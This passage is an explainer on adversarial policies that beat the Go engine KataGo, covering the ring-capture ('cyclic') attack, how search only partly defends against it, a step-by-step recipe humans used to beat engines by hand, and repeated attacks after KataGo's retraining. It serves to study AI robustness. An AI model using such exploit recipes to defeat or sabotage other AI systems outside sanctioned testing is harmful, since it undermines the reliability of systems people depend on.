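The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2 per cent of KataGo's total. Its share of the computation is much higher because KataGo searched for so long in the late training games. Earlier versions of the adversary were much cheaper and did nearly as well at 4,096 visits:

| GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training (2024 estimate) | Win rate at 4,096 visits, early pass barred |
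|---|---|---|
| 164 | 0.8% | close to 0% |
| 750 | 3.5% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 5.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 10.3% | 95.7% |

The last 1,000 GPU-days of training added less than two percentage points at this setting, but they also prepared the adversary for opponents that search longer.

The adversary loses to beginners, which is evidence that it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw. Its training compute is weaker evidence. The adversary used only a small share of what KataGo used, but its 2,223 GPU-days were still more than four times what an early KataGo needed to overtake ELF OpenGo.

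### How the strategy developed

To see how the strategy developed, Wang and colleagues examined versions of the adversary saved after about every tenth of its training. They sampled five games between each version and each of four opponents: two older KataGo networks and the 2022 network, all without search, and the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. All four opponents were prevented from passing early. Each of the adversary's wins came from an important capture that KataGo had misjudged.

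At first these captures followed no clear pattern. The adversary soon did well against the oldest and weakest network, which had trouble counting liberties in many kinds of position, but it improved only slowly against the others.

By about 220 million training steps, the adversary was consistently beating the 2022 network without search, and its games had a recognisable plan. It lured KataGo into building one huge group with few liberties. Around that group it set up many kos and left many single stones in atari, where KataGo could capture them on its next move. Often, when the group had two liberties left, KataGo filled one of them to keep two parts of the group connected, and the adversary then captured the whole group. The group was sometimes a ring but more often not. Tseng and colleagues date the first version that could beat the 2022 network without search to 227 million steps, after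 164 GPU-days, and class its attack as non-cyclic.

The adversary won less often against the oldest network, even though that network was weaker. The network didn't seem any better at recognizing the trap, but it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead. It captured stray stones even when other moves were worth more points, and some of those captures happened to save the big group. Wang and colleagues compare this to human beginners, who often defend at random because they can't tell where a defence is needed.

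From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly captured rings. It now did very well against both the 2022 network and the stronger of the two older ones when they played without search, but it struggled against KataGo with 4,096 visits until nearly 500 million steps. Wang and colleagues think this was mainly because KataGo could often still save the ring until just before the capture, when even a short search may find the threat. They counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the adversary could capture the ring. Successful attacks against 4,096 visits seemed to need a gap of at least three moves, and many of the adversary's attempts at this stage had a shorter one.

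The gap grew towards the end of training. By 498 million steps the adversary had faced opponents using up to 256 visits, and over the last 47 million steps the limit rose to 131,072. The adversary learned to build rings that were already impossible for KataGo to save several moves before the capture, and it began to win consistently against longer searches. Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of 6.4 moves in 25 games that the 498-million-step version won against KataGo at 1,600 visits.

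## More search as a defence

More search lets KataGo look further ahead, which could help if it loses its ring because it notices the danger too late. A little extra search stopped the pass attack, but search helps much less against the cyclic attack. The cyclic adversary still won most of its games when KataGo used ten million visits a move.

### Why unlimited search would work

The superko rule forbids repeating a board position, so the tree of possible games is finite. A search with unlimited time could follow every line to its end and replace the value head's estimates with real results. Wang and colleagues point out that such a player would never make a mistake. KataGo's search formula also pushes it to try every move eventually, because the exploration bonus of a rarely tried move keeps growing until the search tries it.

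But this happens slowly. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) cites a 2007 result by Coquelin and Munos about UCT, an older search algorithm related to KataGo's. In the worst case, the time UCT needs to settle on the right move grows faster than exponentially with tree depth. Games against the cyclic adversary often last more than 350 moves.

Any search that KataGo can afford stops long before the end of the game and relies on the value head, which rates the doomed ring as safe. Suppose the value head rates every move in such a position equally, because it thinks KataGo is winning whatever happens. Q(a) is then the same for all moves, and only the exploration term separates them. The search ends up dividing its visits in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. If the policy head gives each move of the capturing line a probability *p*, and the line is *d* moves long,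 the search first reaches the capture after roughly

1 / p^d visits

With p = 0.1, that is 1,000 visits for a line of three moves, a million for six and 100 million for eight. A real search is less regular, since some moves in the line are natural ones with a high probability and the value head's estimate may reflect the danger shortly before the capture. But the example shows why a trap two moves deeper can take far more visits to detect. Reaching the capture once isn't enough, because one bad result hardly changes an average over thousands of good ones.

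A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about later attacks on KataGo, suspected a "horizon blindspot" of this kind. The collapse would be too many steps ahead for the network to detect, and the search would visit the line too few times to find it.

Researchers knew about a similar weakness in chess. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) studied "shallow traps", positions in which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. These traps were surprisingly common in chess, even in grandmaster games, and UCT failed to identify them. Ramanujan and colleagues considered them unlikely in Go. That may well be true when both players are trying to play well, but the cyclic adversary sets traps on purpose.

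Go networks can also misjudge rare shapes other than rings. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which a player must let the opponent capture several stones and then capture the opponent's stones in return. Another program's network got the value of some positions in this problem backwards, possibly because its training data contained too few examples. A solver designed to prove the outcome still solved the problem after examining 522,342 positions. But this problem was a single local fight, whereas a ring can spread over a large part of the board.

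### Win rates up to ten million visits

The adversary used 600 visits a move in all the games below, and KataGo was free to pass early.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | 95 per cent interval | KataGo's time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% | under 2 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% | 69–91% | 6 to 8 minutes |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% | 58–84% | about an hour or more |

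The times are estimates for home computers. Users in *KataGo speeds of different hardwares*, a thread on the Online-Go forum, report 2,200 to 3,000 visits a second with good consumer graphics cards, and Wang and colleagues estimate that ten million visits take over an hour. The shortest sample game at that setting on *Adversarial policies in Go* lasted 306 moves, so KataGo's 153 moves would take more than six days at an hour each. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search when it beat professionals.

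The intervals for the last two rows overlap heavily, so these games don't show that ten million visits protect KataGo better than one million. An appendix to the paper gives the adversary's win rate at ten million visits as 76.7 per cent instead of 72, a difference well within the uncertainty. But the fall from 97.3 per cent is too large to be chance. KataGo might also have done slightly better without parallel processing, which Wang and colleagues used to finish the games in a reasonable time. They ran 10 search threads at one million visits and 1,024 at ten million, and more threads tend to weaken play for a given number of visits.

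Even so, the extra search helped KataGo far less against the adversary than it would in ordinary play. Increasing the search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to ten million visits, reduced the odds in the adversary's favour from 36 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1, a 14-fold improvement for KataGo. Wang and colleagues' estimates of how KataGo's strength grows with search imply that in ordinary play, ten times as many visits improve its odds about 17-fold.

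Tseng and colleagues later proposed a measure based on the same comparison. They call a program robust in its use of thinking time if its win rate against an attacker rises quickly as it searches more. They compare that rise with the program's results against a copy of itself that has a fixed amount of search.

### How much of the decline is KataGo's doing

A falling win rate doesn't prove that KataGo understands rings better when it searches longer. Wang and colleagues list three other possible causes:

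- The adversary predicts KataGo's replies from the policy head alone, and these predictions get worse as KataGo searches more.
- The adversary trained against at most 131,072 visits, so an opponent with far more search is unfamiliar to it.
- A longer search might simply make KataGo less inclined to build rings. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one, whether or not they can recognise it.

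The first cause clearly matters. An older version of the adversary, trained for 498 million steps, lost more often as KataGo's search increased. The same adversary won all its games in that test when it simulated KataGo's full search instead of only the policy head.

The final adversary's losses at one million visits suggest the same thing. It lost nine of the 50 games, and Pelrine found that in five of those losses it had trapped a ring and was winning before it blundered. In each of the five, the adversary found the right move once it simulated enough of KataGo's search. Ten simulated visits were enough in two of the positions, while the hardest needed 100,000. If it had won all five games, its win rate would have been 92 per cent instead of 82.

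Giving the adversary more visits does not have this effect. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits a move. Using more than 600 brought no gain and may have made it weaker. Wang and colleagues conclude that its strategy doesn't benefit from looking further ahead. Another likely reason is that extra visits only help it work out more precisely how to beat a KataGo that doesn't search.

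### The same positions with more search

Wang and colleagues tested KataGo's judgement directly by taking positions from games it had lost and letting it search them again for longer. The adversary makes no moves in this test, so its predictions and training don't affect the result, and KataGo can't avoid the ring because the ring is already on the board.

Pelrine picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits against the 498-million-step adversary. Each was the last position in its game from which KataGo could still win if both sides played their best moves, and Pelrine favoured positions where the right and wrong moves were clear. Some moves still didn't decide whether the ring would be captured, typically because they made a threat that the opponent had to answer first. The last column of the table shows a second test, with six positions in which the capture came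 only three moves after the fatal mistake.

| Visits | Winning move (of ten) | Inconclusive | Losing move | Winning move in three-move traps (of six) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

At 500,000 visits, which take about three or four minutes on the hardware above, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. It also solved five of the six three-move traps. It still got the sixth wrong at one million visits but solved it at 2.5 million. So longer search improves KataGo's judgement of rings, and the decline in the adversary's win rate is probably not just a side effect of its bad predictions.

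The improvement took a lot of search, though. Even 5,000 visits weren't enough to overcome any three-move trap, although by the formula above, 1,000 should be enough if each move has a probability of 10 per cent. The policy head probably gave some of the key moves a much lower probability. More search also didn't always help. In one of the ten positions, KataGo preferred a winning move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000, and a winning move again at 250,000.

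These were also fairly easy traps, since the adversary that set them had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits. Wang and colleagues therefore took five more positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost at one million visits. Each position was again KataGo's last chance to win. Given a billion visits for each, it chose a losing move in all five. A home computer would need about four or five days to search a billion visits for a single move, and Wang and colleagues estimate that this is roughly a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other.

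KataGo had already gone wrong in all five positions with a search of one million visits, so they are a sample of its worst cases. With only five positions, the result is compatible with KataGo going wrong about half the time at a billion visits, even in positions like these. But it does show that a thousand times more search would not reliably have saved the games KataGo lost.

### Deeper traps

The final adversary also seems to set deeper traps, with more moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture. Wang and colleagues compared 25 games that the 498-million-step version won against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 that the final version won against KataGo at ten million visits. They counted the moves needed for the fastest possible capture, plus any delaying moves KataGo played, since those could also have misled its search.

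| | 498-million-step adversary, KataGo at 1,600 visits | Final adversary, KataGo at 10 million visits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of moves | 6.36 | 8.36 |
| Standard deviation | 2.87 | 2.69 |
| Traps of only three moves | 6 of 25 | none (the shortest was 5) |

A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4 per cent of the time if the two groups had the same mean (p = 0.014). The later positions also looked more complex to Pelrine, with more plausible moves to search.

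The comparison doesn't show that training alone made the traps deeper, because KataGo's search also differed between the groups. The comparison included only games the adversary won, and a search of ten million visits would have caught many shallow traps and turned those games into losses. This selection could matter quite a lot, although Wang and colleagues argue that it can't matter much because the adversary won about three quarters of its games at that setting. If the traps in the remaining quarter had all been three moves deep, the average over all the games would have been about 7.1, and most of the two-move difference would disappear. The better evidence that the adversary adapted is that its traps grew deeper during training, even against the same opponents.

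The computation required also favours the attacker. The adversary only has to learn to set deeper traps once, during training, while KataGo has to search longer on every move of every game. At ten million visits, KataGo did roughly 30,000 times as much computation per move as the adversary.

Wang and colleagues call search "not a practical defense" in one part of their paper and "a practical tool" for making programs more robust in another. Both descriptions fit the results, because search only partly closes the weakness. Searching for a few minutes a move would have exposed most of the traps set by an adversary that had trained against short searches, but even days a move were not enough for the five positions from the final adversary's games. No practical number of visits guarantees safety, because an attacker can train against a longer search and look for traps that lie beyond it. Tseng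 and colleagues found similarly mixed results for networks that had trained on cyclic positions. Longer search stopped some new adversaries almost completely, but others still won a large share of their games.

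## People using the attack by hand

A person can carry out the cyclic attack without a computer's help. A strong amateur learned it and used it to beat KataGo and other engines, a result made famous in early 2023 by headlines such as Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. This is easy to confuse with a different result, that the adversary, the program that found the attack, is itself weaker than ordinary amateurs. Neither result was obvious beforehand. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had assumed that the adversary was a strong all-round player and that no human could copy it.

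### Pelrine's games

The amateur was Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team. The explainer tentatively puts him at 6 dan, based on the American Go Association's game database, and compares that to an international master in chess. Vice, following the Financial Times, put him one level below the top amateur rank, which is also 6 dan on a scale that ends at 7. Pelrine's biography gives no rank but mentions that he teaches Go and has twice represented the United States at international events. He is much stronger than most Go players, but in ordinary play he would have no realistic chance against an engine that beats professionals.

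Pelrine studied the adversary's game records beforehand and had no computer assistance while playing, according to *Human games*, a page from FAR AI, the research organisation where he and several co-authors worked. Vice wrote that he won "by using suggestions from another computer program", which could suggest that a computer was feeding him moves.

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
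| JBXKata005 | Even games | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Bot received 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | Won at every handicap |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005, a customised KataGo bot ranked 9 dan, was the strongest bot available to play on the KGS server at the time. Its operators had no connection with the research team. In the one game Pelrine lost to it, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

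Fourteen wins in 15 games gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 68 to nearly 100 per cent for the true win rate. The worse results against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits could easily be due to chance, because so few games were played. Wang and colleagues don't say how many attempts Pelrine made at 100,000 visits, so his wins show that a human can beat the engines at that setting but not how reliably.

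Pelrine beat KataGo at 100,000 visits. That is fewer than the ten million at which the adversary had beaten it, but still nearly 800 times the 128 or so at which Wang and colleagues consider the 2022 network superhuman. Pelrine's opponent also used a newer network, which Wu had trained for a tournament and which FAR AI expected to be at least as strong.

The handicap games show how large the mistake is. At about 14 points a stone, nine stones are worth more than 100 points, and Wang and colleagues say a professional with that head start would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time. But capturing one large ring can erase that entire lead.

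### The recipe and a game that follows it

Wang and colleagues describe the method in outline, and the explainer adds practical advice. Together they give these steps:

1. Build a small group inside the area the engine controls, and let the engine surround it. The surrounding stones should join up into a ring.
2. Surround the ring loosely from the outside. The outer stones don't need to be alive, but they must stop the ring from breaking out.
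3. Fill the ring's liberties. Keep going even if a count of liberties says you will lose the race, because the engine will often play elsewhere. Answer only the threats that matter.
4. Throughout the game, keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win.

The explainer recommends an inside group with barely enough room to live, while the adversary often uses one that looks dead. A player can also start the encirclement late, using "dead" stones already in the engine's territory.

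Pelrine's win over KataGo at 100,000 visits followed this plan. He played White, and by move 36 he had set up the inside group towards the top right. By move 95 he had arranged the position so that KataGo's best move was to complete the ring, which meant KataGo could fall into the trap without any particular tendency to form rings. By move 122 he had surrounded the ring, but he still had to make the capture certain before KataGo detected the threat and defended. By move 210 none of KataGo's stones in the top right could escape, and KataGo resigned.

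Wang and colleagues give the key moments of three more of his games:

| Opponent | Pelrine's colour | Inside group or frame of the ring in place | Ring surrounded | Engine resigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | White | Move 36 | Move 122 | Move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | White | Move 61 | Move 156 | Move 199 |
| JBXKata005, even game | Black | Move 41 | Move 133 | Move 237 |
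| JBXKata005, nine stones | White | Move 38 | Move 141 | Move 227 |

The encirclement took between 86 and 103 moves, counting both players, so each engine had more than 40 turns to react. Even after its stones were surrounded, Leela Zero could have saved them at move 156 by capturing one of the groups around them. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had many gaps at move 141, and the bot could easily have made a living group inside it or captured key stones. His play didn't have to be precise, because the engines failed to use the chances he left them.

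In the even game against JBXKata005, the ring could no longer be saved by move 189, although it still had several liberties. Pelrine captured it 48 moves later.

### Whose win was it?

One commenter on the explainer called it misleading to say humans could now beat the best Go programs, because people were carrying out a strategy that a large and costly KataGo-style training run had found. The commenter also argued that if someone queried a simulated Magnus Carlsen millions of times and trained a program to beat it, it would be doubtful that the person had really beaten Carlsen.

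The explainer's author compared the attack to ordinary preparation. Chess players study their opponents with computers and play the refutations they find, and nobody credits the computer with the win. A person can't memorise a complete tree of winning moves, so the player has to turn the computer's discovery into a general idea and apply it to positions they never studied with it. The author would view these wins differently if the trick were a few fixed moves that made the opponent collapse.

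Pelrine's games fit the second view better, because he used the idea against engines that the adversary had not trained on and in handicap games that began from quite different positions. Shin Jin-seo's memorised opening in Seoul also came from studying KataGo. But the objection holds for discovering the weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had won with this trick before the adversary found it. The games show that a strong player can learn the weakness from a program's records, but they don't show that players would have found it on their own.

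### Other players

Players on the Online-Go server began trying the attack about two months before Pelrine's wins became news. In a thread on the server's forum, *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player posted diagrams and explained that surrounding KataGo's ring from inside and outside was enough, because KataGo would not defend it. The player admitted that getting KataGo to build the ring was "another question".

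Another player soon got a KataGo bot to give up a very large group but still lost the game, for the same reason that Pelrine lost his one game to JBXKata005. A third player then announced a win, under Japanese rules, over a bot that used 50 playouts a move (a playout is nearly the same as a visit). A 3-dan amateur probably meant this game when he reported, in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, that a 5-kyu player had made the exploit work.

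A 5-kyu player is ten ranks below Pelrine, so this win is some evidence that the trick doesn't require expert skill. But Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's 2022 network is not yet superhuman at 50 visits, and one announced success doesn't show how many attempts failed before it. These games therefore don't fully support Nate Morse's 2026 remark that anyone can do it. According to the explainer's more cautious account, its readers probably couldn't beat the engine themselves, but the recipe seems reliable for someone with good basic Go skills.

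At least one other person seems to have matched Pelrine's most extreme result. In a comment on the explainer, Tony Wang, the paper's other lead author, pointed to a player on the Chinese video site Bilibili who appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo by hand after giving them nine stones.

Wang and colleagues also report that other people have used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, another neural-network engine. The win over FineArt is notable because that engine usually beats professionals who start with two handicap stones. The paper doesn't give the number of games or the engines' settings, so it is unclear how often the attack works against each engine.

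The evidence is thinner for Golaxy, another strong Chinese engine. In early 2023 the team knew only of a Bilibili video in which Golaxy and FineArt misjudged prepared positions with rings. Wang warned that even if an engine misjudges such positions, a player might not be able to reach them from an empty board. *Adversarial policies in Go* has since listed Golaxy among the engines vulnerable to the attack.

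Pelrine later learned a newer version of the attack and beat a KataGo network that had trained on cyclic positions.

### The adversary against other engines

The adversary did much worse than Pelrine against engines other than KataGo. Wang and colleagues ran it against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without retraining it.

| Opponent | Search per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95 per cent interval |
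|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 visits | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | about 3–12% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | about 1–8% |

Both engines were probably superhuman at these settings. Each won most of its games against the 2022 network at 128 visits, and an earlier, weaker ELF network had beaten leading professionals with the same 80,000 rollouts.

The adversary's win rates are low, but high for such a weak player. Tony Wang noted that, by the usual rating formula, someone who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's top-rated human would rank among the best 250 players in the world. The adversary loses to Wang, who calls himself a weak amateur. It beat Leela Zero and ELF with the cyclic attack.

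In two of the games against Leela Zero on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary owned every point on the board at the end. It won one by 354.5 points as Black and the other by 367.5 as White, which is the full 361 points minus or plus 6.5 points of komi. The researchers had switched off resignation, so Leela Zero presumably went on playing lost positions until it had nothing left. The games lasted 625 and 778 moves.

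The win rates were low partly because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so it often mispredicted Leela Zero's and ELF's moves. The team ran the test this way because modelling the other engines properly would have taken a lot of extra programming, and they weren't sure it would help.

An experienced Go player who commented on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suggested another reason. The adversary has learned specific sequences that lead KataGo into building a ring. Other engines misjudge the finished ring just as badly, but while it is forming they may choose different moves than KataGo when several seem to win easily, in which case the adversary's sequences no longer work.

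David Wu wrote in RobertJasiek's thread that he had tested Leela Zero, ELF and, he thought, a third program called MiniGo on cyclic positions in 2020 or 2021, and that all of them misjudged the positions in the same way. Wu therefore knew of the weakness before the adversary existed, but only as a fault in certain positions, not as a way to win games.

Pelrine's results against Leela Zero support the commenter's explanation. He won six of nine games at 4,096 visits and also won at 100,000, while the adversary won about one game in 16 at 40,000. The comparison is rough because the settings differed. A person who understands the aim can find another way to build the ring when the engine plays an unexpected move, but the adversary lacks that general understanding.

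### The adversary against people

Tony Wang, a novice, beat the final cyclic adversary twice, by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black. Wang also beat the pass adversary twice, by much larger margins of 314.5 and 253.5 points.

For a larger sample, the team let anyone play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and ended up at around 17 kyu, 22 ranks below Pelrine. KGS ranks also tend to be slightly more generous than European ones.

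The rank may even overstate the program's strength. Some of its opponents on KGS were other bots, and Wang and colleagues report that it managed to use the cyclic attack against them. Any such wins would have raised its rank without showing how well it plays against people. Wang's two wins also suggest that the rank is too high, since a player weaker than 20 kyu should usually lose to one at 17 kyu, but two games are very little evidence. Still, a player in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* went too far in writing that "any human can beat" the adversary, because a 17-kyu player would normally beat someone who had just learned the rules.

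All these games are flawed as a test because the adversary modelled its human opponents as the 2022 KataGo network without search, so it planned for replies that a beginner would rarely make. Bad predictions had already made it delay winning captures in some games against KataGo. This mistake should be more common against a person, who is more likely to notice the threat.

Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, because their adversaries also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo. That argument is only partly convincing. The pass adversary lost most of its games against an older network, but the cyclic adversary beat the same network easily. The cyclic adversary struggled only against an even older and weaker network that defended needlessly, much as beginners do. Results against that weaker network are therefore probably the better guide to games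 against novices.

With accurate predictions, the adversary would know when a person was about to save the ring, but it would then have to win by ordinary play, and it learned only from games against KataGo. Pelrine's analysis of its losses lists low general skill at Go as one possible cause of its mistakes. Testing the adversary with a model of human play would show how much the bad predictions hurt it, but Wang and colleagues didn't do this. Even if a better model improved its rank by ten, to about 7 kyu, it would still be an ordinary amateur, weaker than the 5-kyu player who reportedly used its trick.

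## KataGo's training on cyclic positions

Before the cyclic attack appeared in late 2022, David Wu had dealt by hand with several other weaknesses that self-play had left in KataGo. He had either given the network extra information or trained it on chosen positions. For the cyclic attack, he again trained it on chosen positions.

### Earlier weaknesses

The best-known weakness of self-taught Go programs is the ladder, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. Each chasing move leaves the group with one liberty and each escaping move brings it back to two, until the group hits the edge and dies or reaches a friendly stone and gets away. The result can depend on a stone on the far side of the board, dozens of moves ahead. One player explained in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* that self-taught programs sometimes chase when the ladder fails and sometimes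 run when it works.

KataGo's code helps the network by playing ladders out and marking the stones that a ladder would capture. The network receives these marks as input, along with marks for stones whose group has one, two or three liberties. The liberty marks help less with large groups, because a ring often has more than three liberties while there is still time to save it. The network then has to estimate the number of liberties itself.

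The Flying Dagger, a long and complicated corner opening named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, was another widespread weakness. Tony Wang wrote in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that top programs now have targeted countermeasures against both ladders and the Flying Dagger, so neither wins consistently against them any more.

KataGo trained on chosen positions from one famous problem, Igo Hatsuyoron 120, which other modern programs all got wrong. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a week of training on 28 GPUs in which about 70 per cent of the self-play games started from positions in that problem. The share of games that started from cyclic positions was hundreds of times smaller, because Wu wanted KataGo to stay strong in normal games.

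### The patch of December 2022

In mid-December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's official training run so that 0.08 per cent of its self-play games started from positions with a cyclic attack already under way. Wu wrote the first positions by hand, based on the adversary's strategy. Later ones came from the adversary's games and from online players who had found other kinds of ring, as *Beyond the Board* explains. The share of these games grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

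Until then KataGo had trained on very few such positions. Wu estimated that large rings that aren't otherwise safe occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. In *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum thread, he wrote that even professional games contain too few examples to train on, and that the adversary made it much easier to generate them. Another player in the thread suggested training on toroidal Go, a variant in which opposite edges of the board join and rings are more common.

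KataGo learns from these games as it does from any other self-play. If the attack is far enough along, the search finds the capture even though the network rates the ring as safe. One side then loses the ring and the game, and training corrects the network's judgement of the position.

The network also needs examples of rings that survive. If every ring in its training died, it could learn that rings are always dead, and it would then waste moves defending safe ones or give up rings it could save. The player who described the ladder mistakes also argued that a program that hasn't learned the concept of rings will mistake wins for losses as well as losses for wins, and that learning it should reduce both errors.

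Wu had compared positions where a chain of stones surrounded an enemy group and joined up with itself to positions where the surrounding chain did not close into a loop. KataGo consistently misjudged the first kind and had no trouble with the second. Training on near-identical pairs like these would force the network to detect the closed loop. Self-play also produces some contrasting examples, since the player with the loop may defend it in time in one game and too late in the next.

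After two months, Wu reported a "dramatic shift" in KataGo's predictions for many cyclic positions. The predictions were still improving with each new network, though some kinds of position seemed harder to learn than others.

### The original adversary stops winning

The patch worked against the adversary that had prompted it. That adversary had won nearly every game against the 2022 network, even when KataGo used 4,096 visits, but its win rate fell steadily as new networks came out. Against a network released in May 2023, it won 118 of 2,000 games (5.9 per cent) when KataGo played without search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack researchers' website. When KataGo used 32 visits, which is still very little search, the adversary won none of 50 games, though a sample that small can't rule out a true win rate of up to about 7 per cent.

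These results left open whether KataGo had learned to judge rings in general or only the rings this adversary made. The player in the Online-Go thread had set out both possibilities. Image classifiers trained on one set of misleading pictures often remain just as vulnerable to slightly different ones. But the attacks on KataGo fell into a few clear categories, such as early passing and rings, so perhaps the network could learn them one at a time until it had no obvious weaknesses left. It wouldn't need to judge every ring correctly, only well enough for the search to make up for its mistakes.

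### The attack returns three times

The researchers fine-tuned the old adversary against the patched networks. This worked against all three official networks they tried.

| KataGo network | Time since the patch | Fine-tuning | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
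| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The adversary used 600 visits a move throughout. The first round of fine-tuning started from the original adversary, and the other two started from the adversary the first round produced. Including all earlier training, the three attacks used 13, 13 and 9 per cent as much computation as training the networks they beat.

In the first return, the adversary won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but now in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner. A few months earlier, a commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had predicted something similar, arguing that if the network couldn't recognise rings in general, it would learn to defend against them in one corner and then lose to them in another. The commenter also expected the network to forget old defences as it learned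 new ones, but the May 2023 result doesn't show that, since the network still beat the original adversary.

Wang and colleagues noted that the fine-tuned adversary needed more computation for each percentage point of win rate than the original had. They thought that if KataGo trained much more on cyclic positions, exploiting it might eventually take too much computation to be practical.

The attack returned a second time against the December 2023 network, which had trained on cyclic positions for more than twice as long. The new adversary built a different shape inside the ring, with a "double cut" where the two sides' stones cut each other off. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, follows one of the adversary's games against KataGo at 65,536 visits. The outline of the inside group appeared around move 65, and KataGo had loosely surrounded it by move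 98. The adversary completed the double cut at move 122 and then began to surround the ring. KataGo could still have escaped at move 210 but didn't, and it lost the ring seven moves later.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary to KataGo's training. The researchers responded with an adversary that builds larger, oblong rings, and it beat the May 2024 network. In one game at 65,536 visits, KataGo made its fatal mistake at move 198, when it closed the ring. The adversary didn't capture the ring until move 233. It had earlier connected some of its surrounding stones to give them more liberties, which may have put the capture too far ahead for KataGo's search to find in time.

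The rows of the table aren't comparable enough to show that KataGo became easier to beat the longer it trained on rings. Each adversary followed its own training schedule, and the two later networks have a newer design that takes less compute to run than the 60-block network of May 2023, which by itself reduces the GPU-days an attack needs. The third round of fine-tuning took more training steps than the first, 216 million compared with 168 million.

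Still, these results give no sign that the attack was getting harder to revive. Extra search also gave KataGo little protection against the last adversary. The odds favoured the adversary 3 to 1 when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and about 1.3 to 1 when it used 65,536. The same increase would improve KataGo's odds about 30-fold in ordinary play, by Wang and colleagues' estimates for the 2022 network.

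### How strong a test of retraining was this?

Tseng and colleagues write in their introduction that fine-tuning raised the adversary's win rate from zero to 92 per cent, with only 8 per cent of the computation used for the defence. They don't give the number of visits there, but the win rate is higher than any in the table, so KataGo was probably using less search.

By the paper's estimates, KataGo's official run used about 18,400 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2024. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network used about 1,450 over both rounds of fine-tuning, or 8 per cent as much. This percentage seems to be based on all of KataGo's training since the patch, but more than 99 per cent of its games in this period were ordinary self-play. If 0.3 per cent started from cyclic positions and took as much compute as other games, the defence itself used about 55 GPU-days.

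By that measure, the attackers put in far more than the defender. The three renewed attacks show that a small amount of training on hand-picked positions doesn't protect KataGo against an attacker who adapts. They don't show that retraining has to fail, and the researchers later tried much more of it themselves. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that KataGo's training was small in scale. They also think it made attacks more complicated and may have narrowed the range of attacks that work, since the new adversaries won less often than the original had against the 2022 network.

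### The gift attack

While looking for other weaknesses in the patched networks, Tseng and colleagues found an attack that did not use a ring. They started another adversary from an early version of the original one, saved before it had learned to build rings. After fine-tuning, it won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. They estimate that this network is superhuman at 64 visits or more. Training the adversary took 1,865 GPU-days in total, about 6 per cent of the compute used to train the network.

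The adversary wins because KataGo gives it two stones for no reason. In this invented corner, KataGo plays Black (X). The white stones belong to a larger group that Black has surrounded. The group has one eye elsewhere and needs another to live.

```
3  O O X .
2  O O X X
1  . X . X
   A B C D
```

White can't make an eye here if Black answers correctly. If White plays A1, Black connects at C1. Black can therefore leave the corner alone, but KataGo plays there anyway:

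1. Black plays A1. The two black stones on A1 and B1 now have only one liberty, C1.
2. White plays C1 and captures both.
3. Black wants to play B1, which would capture the white stone on C1. But the board would then look exactly as it did before step 1, and positional superko forbids that.
4. Black has to play elsewhere. If White can ignore that move, White plays B1, which turns A1 into a second eye and brings the dead group back to life.

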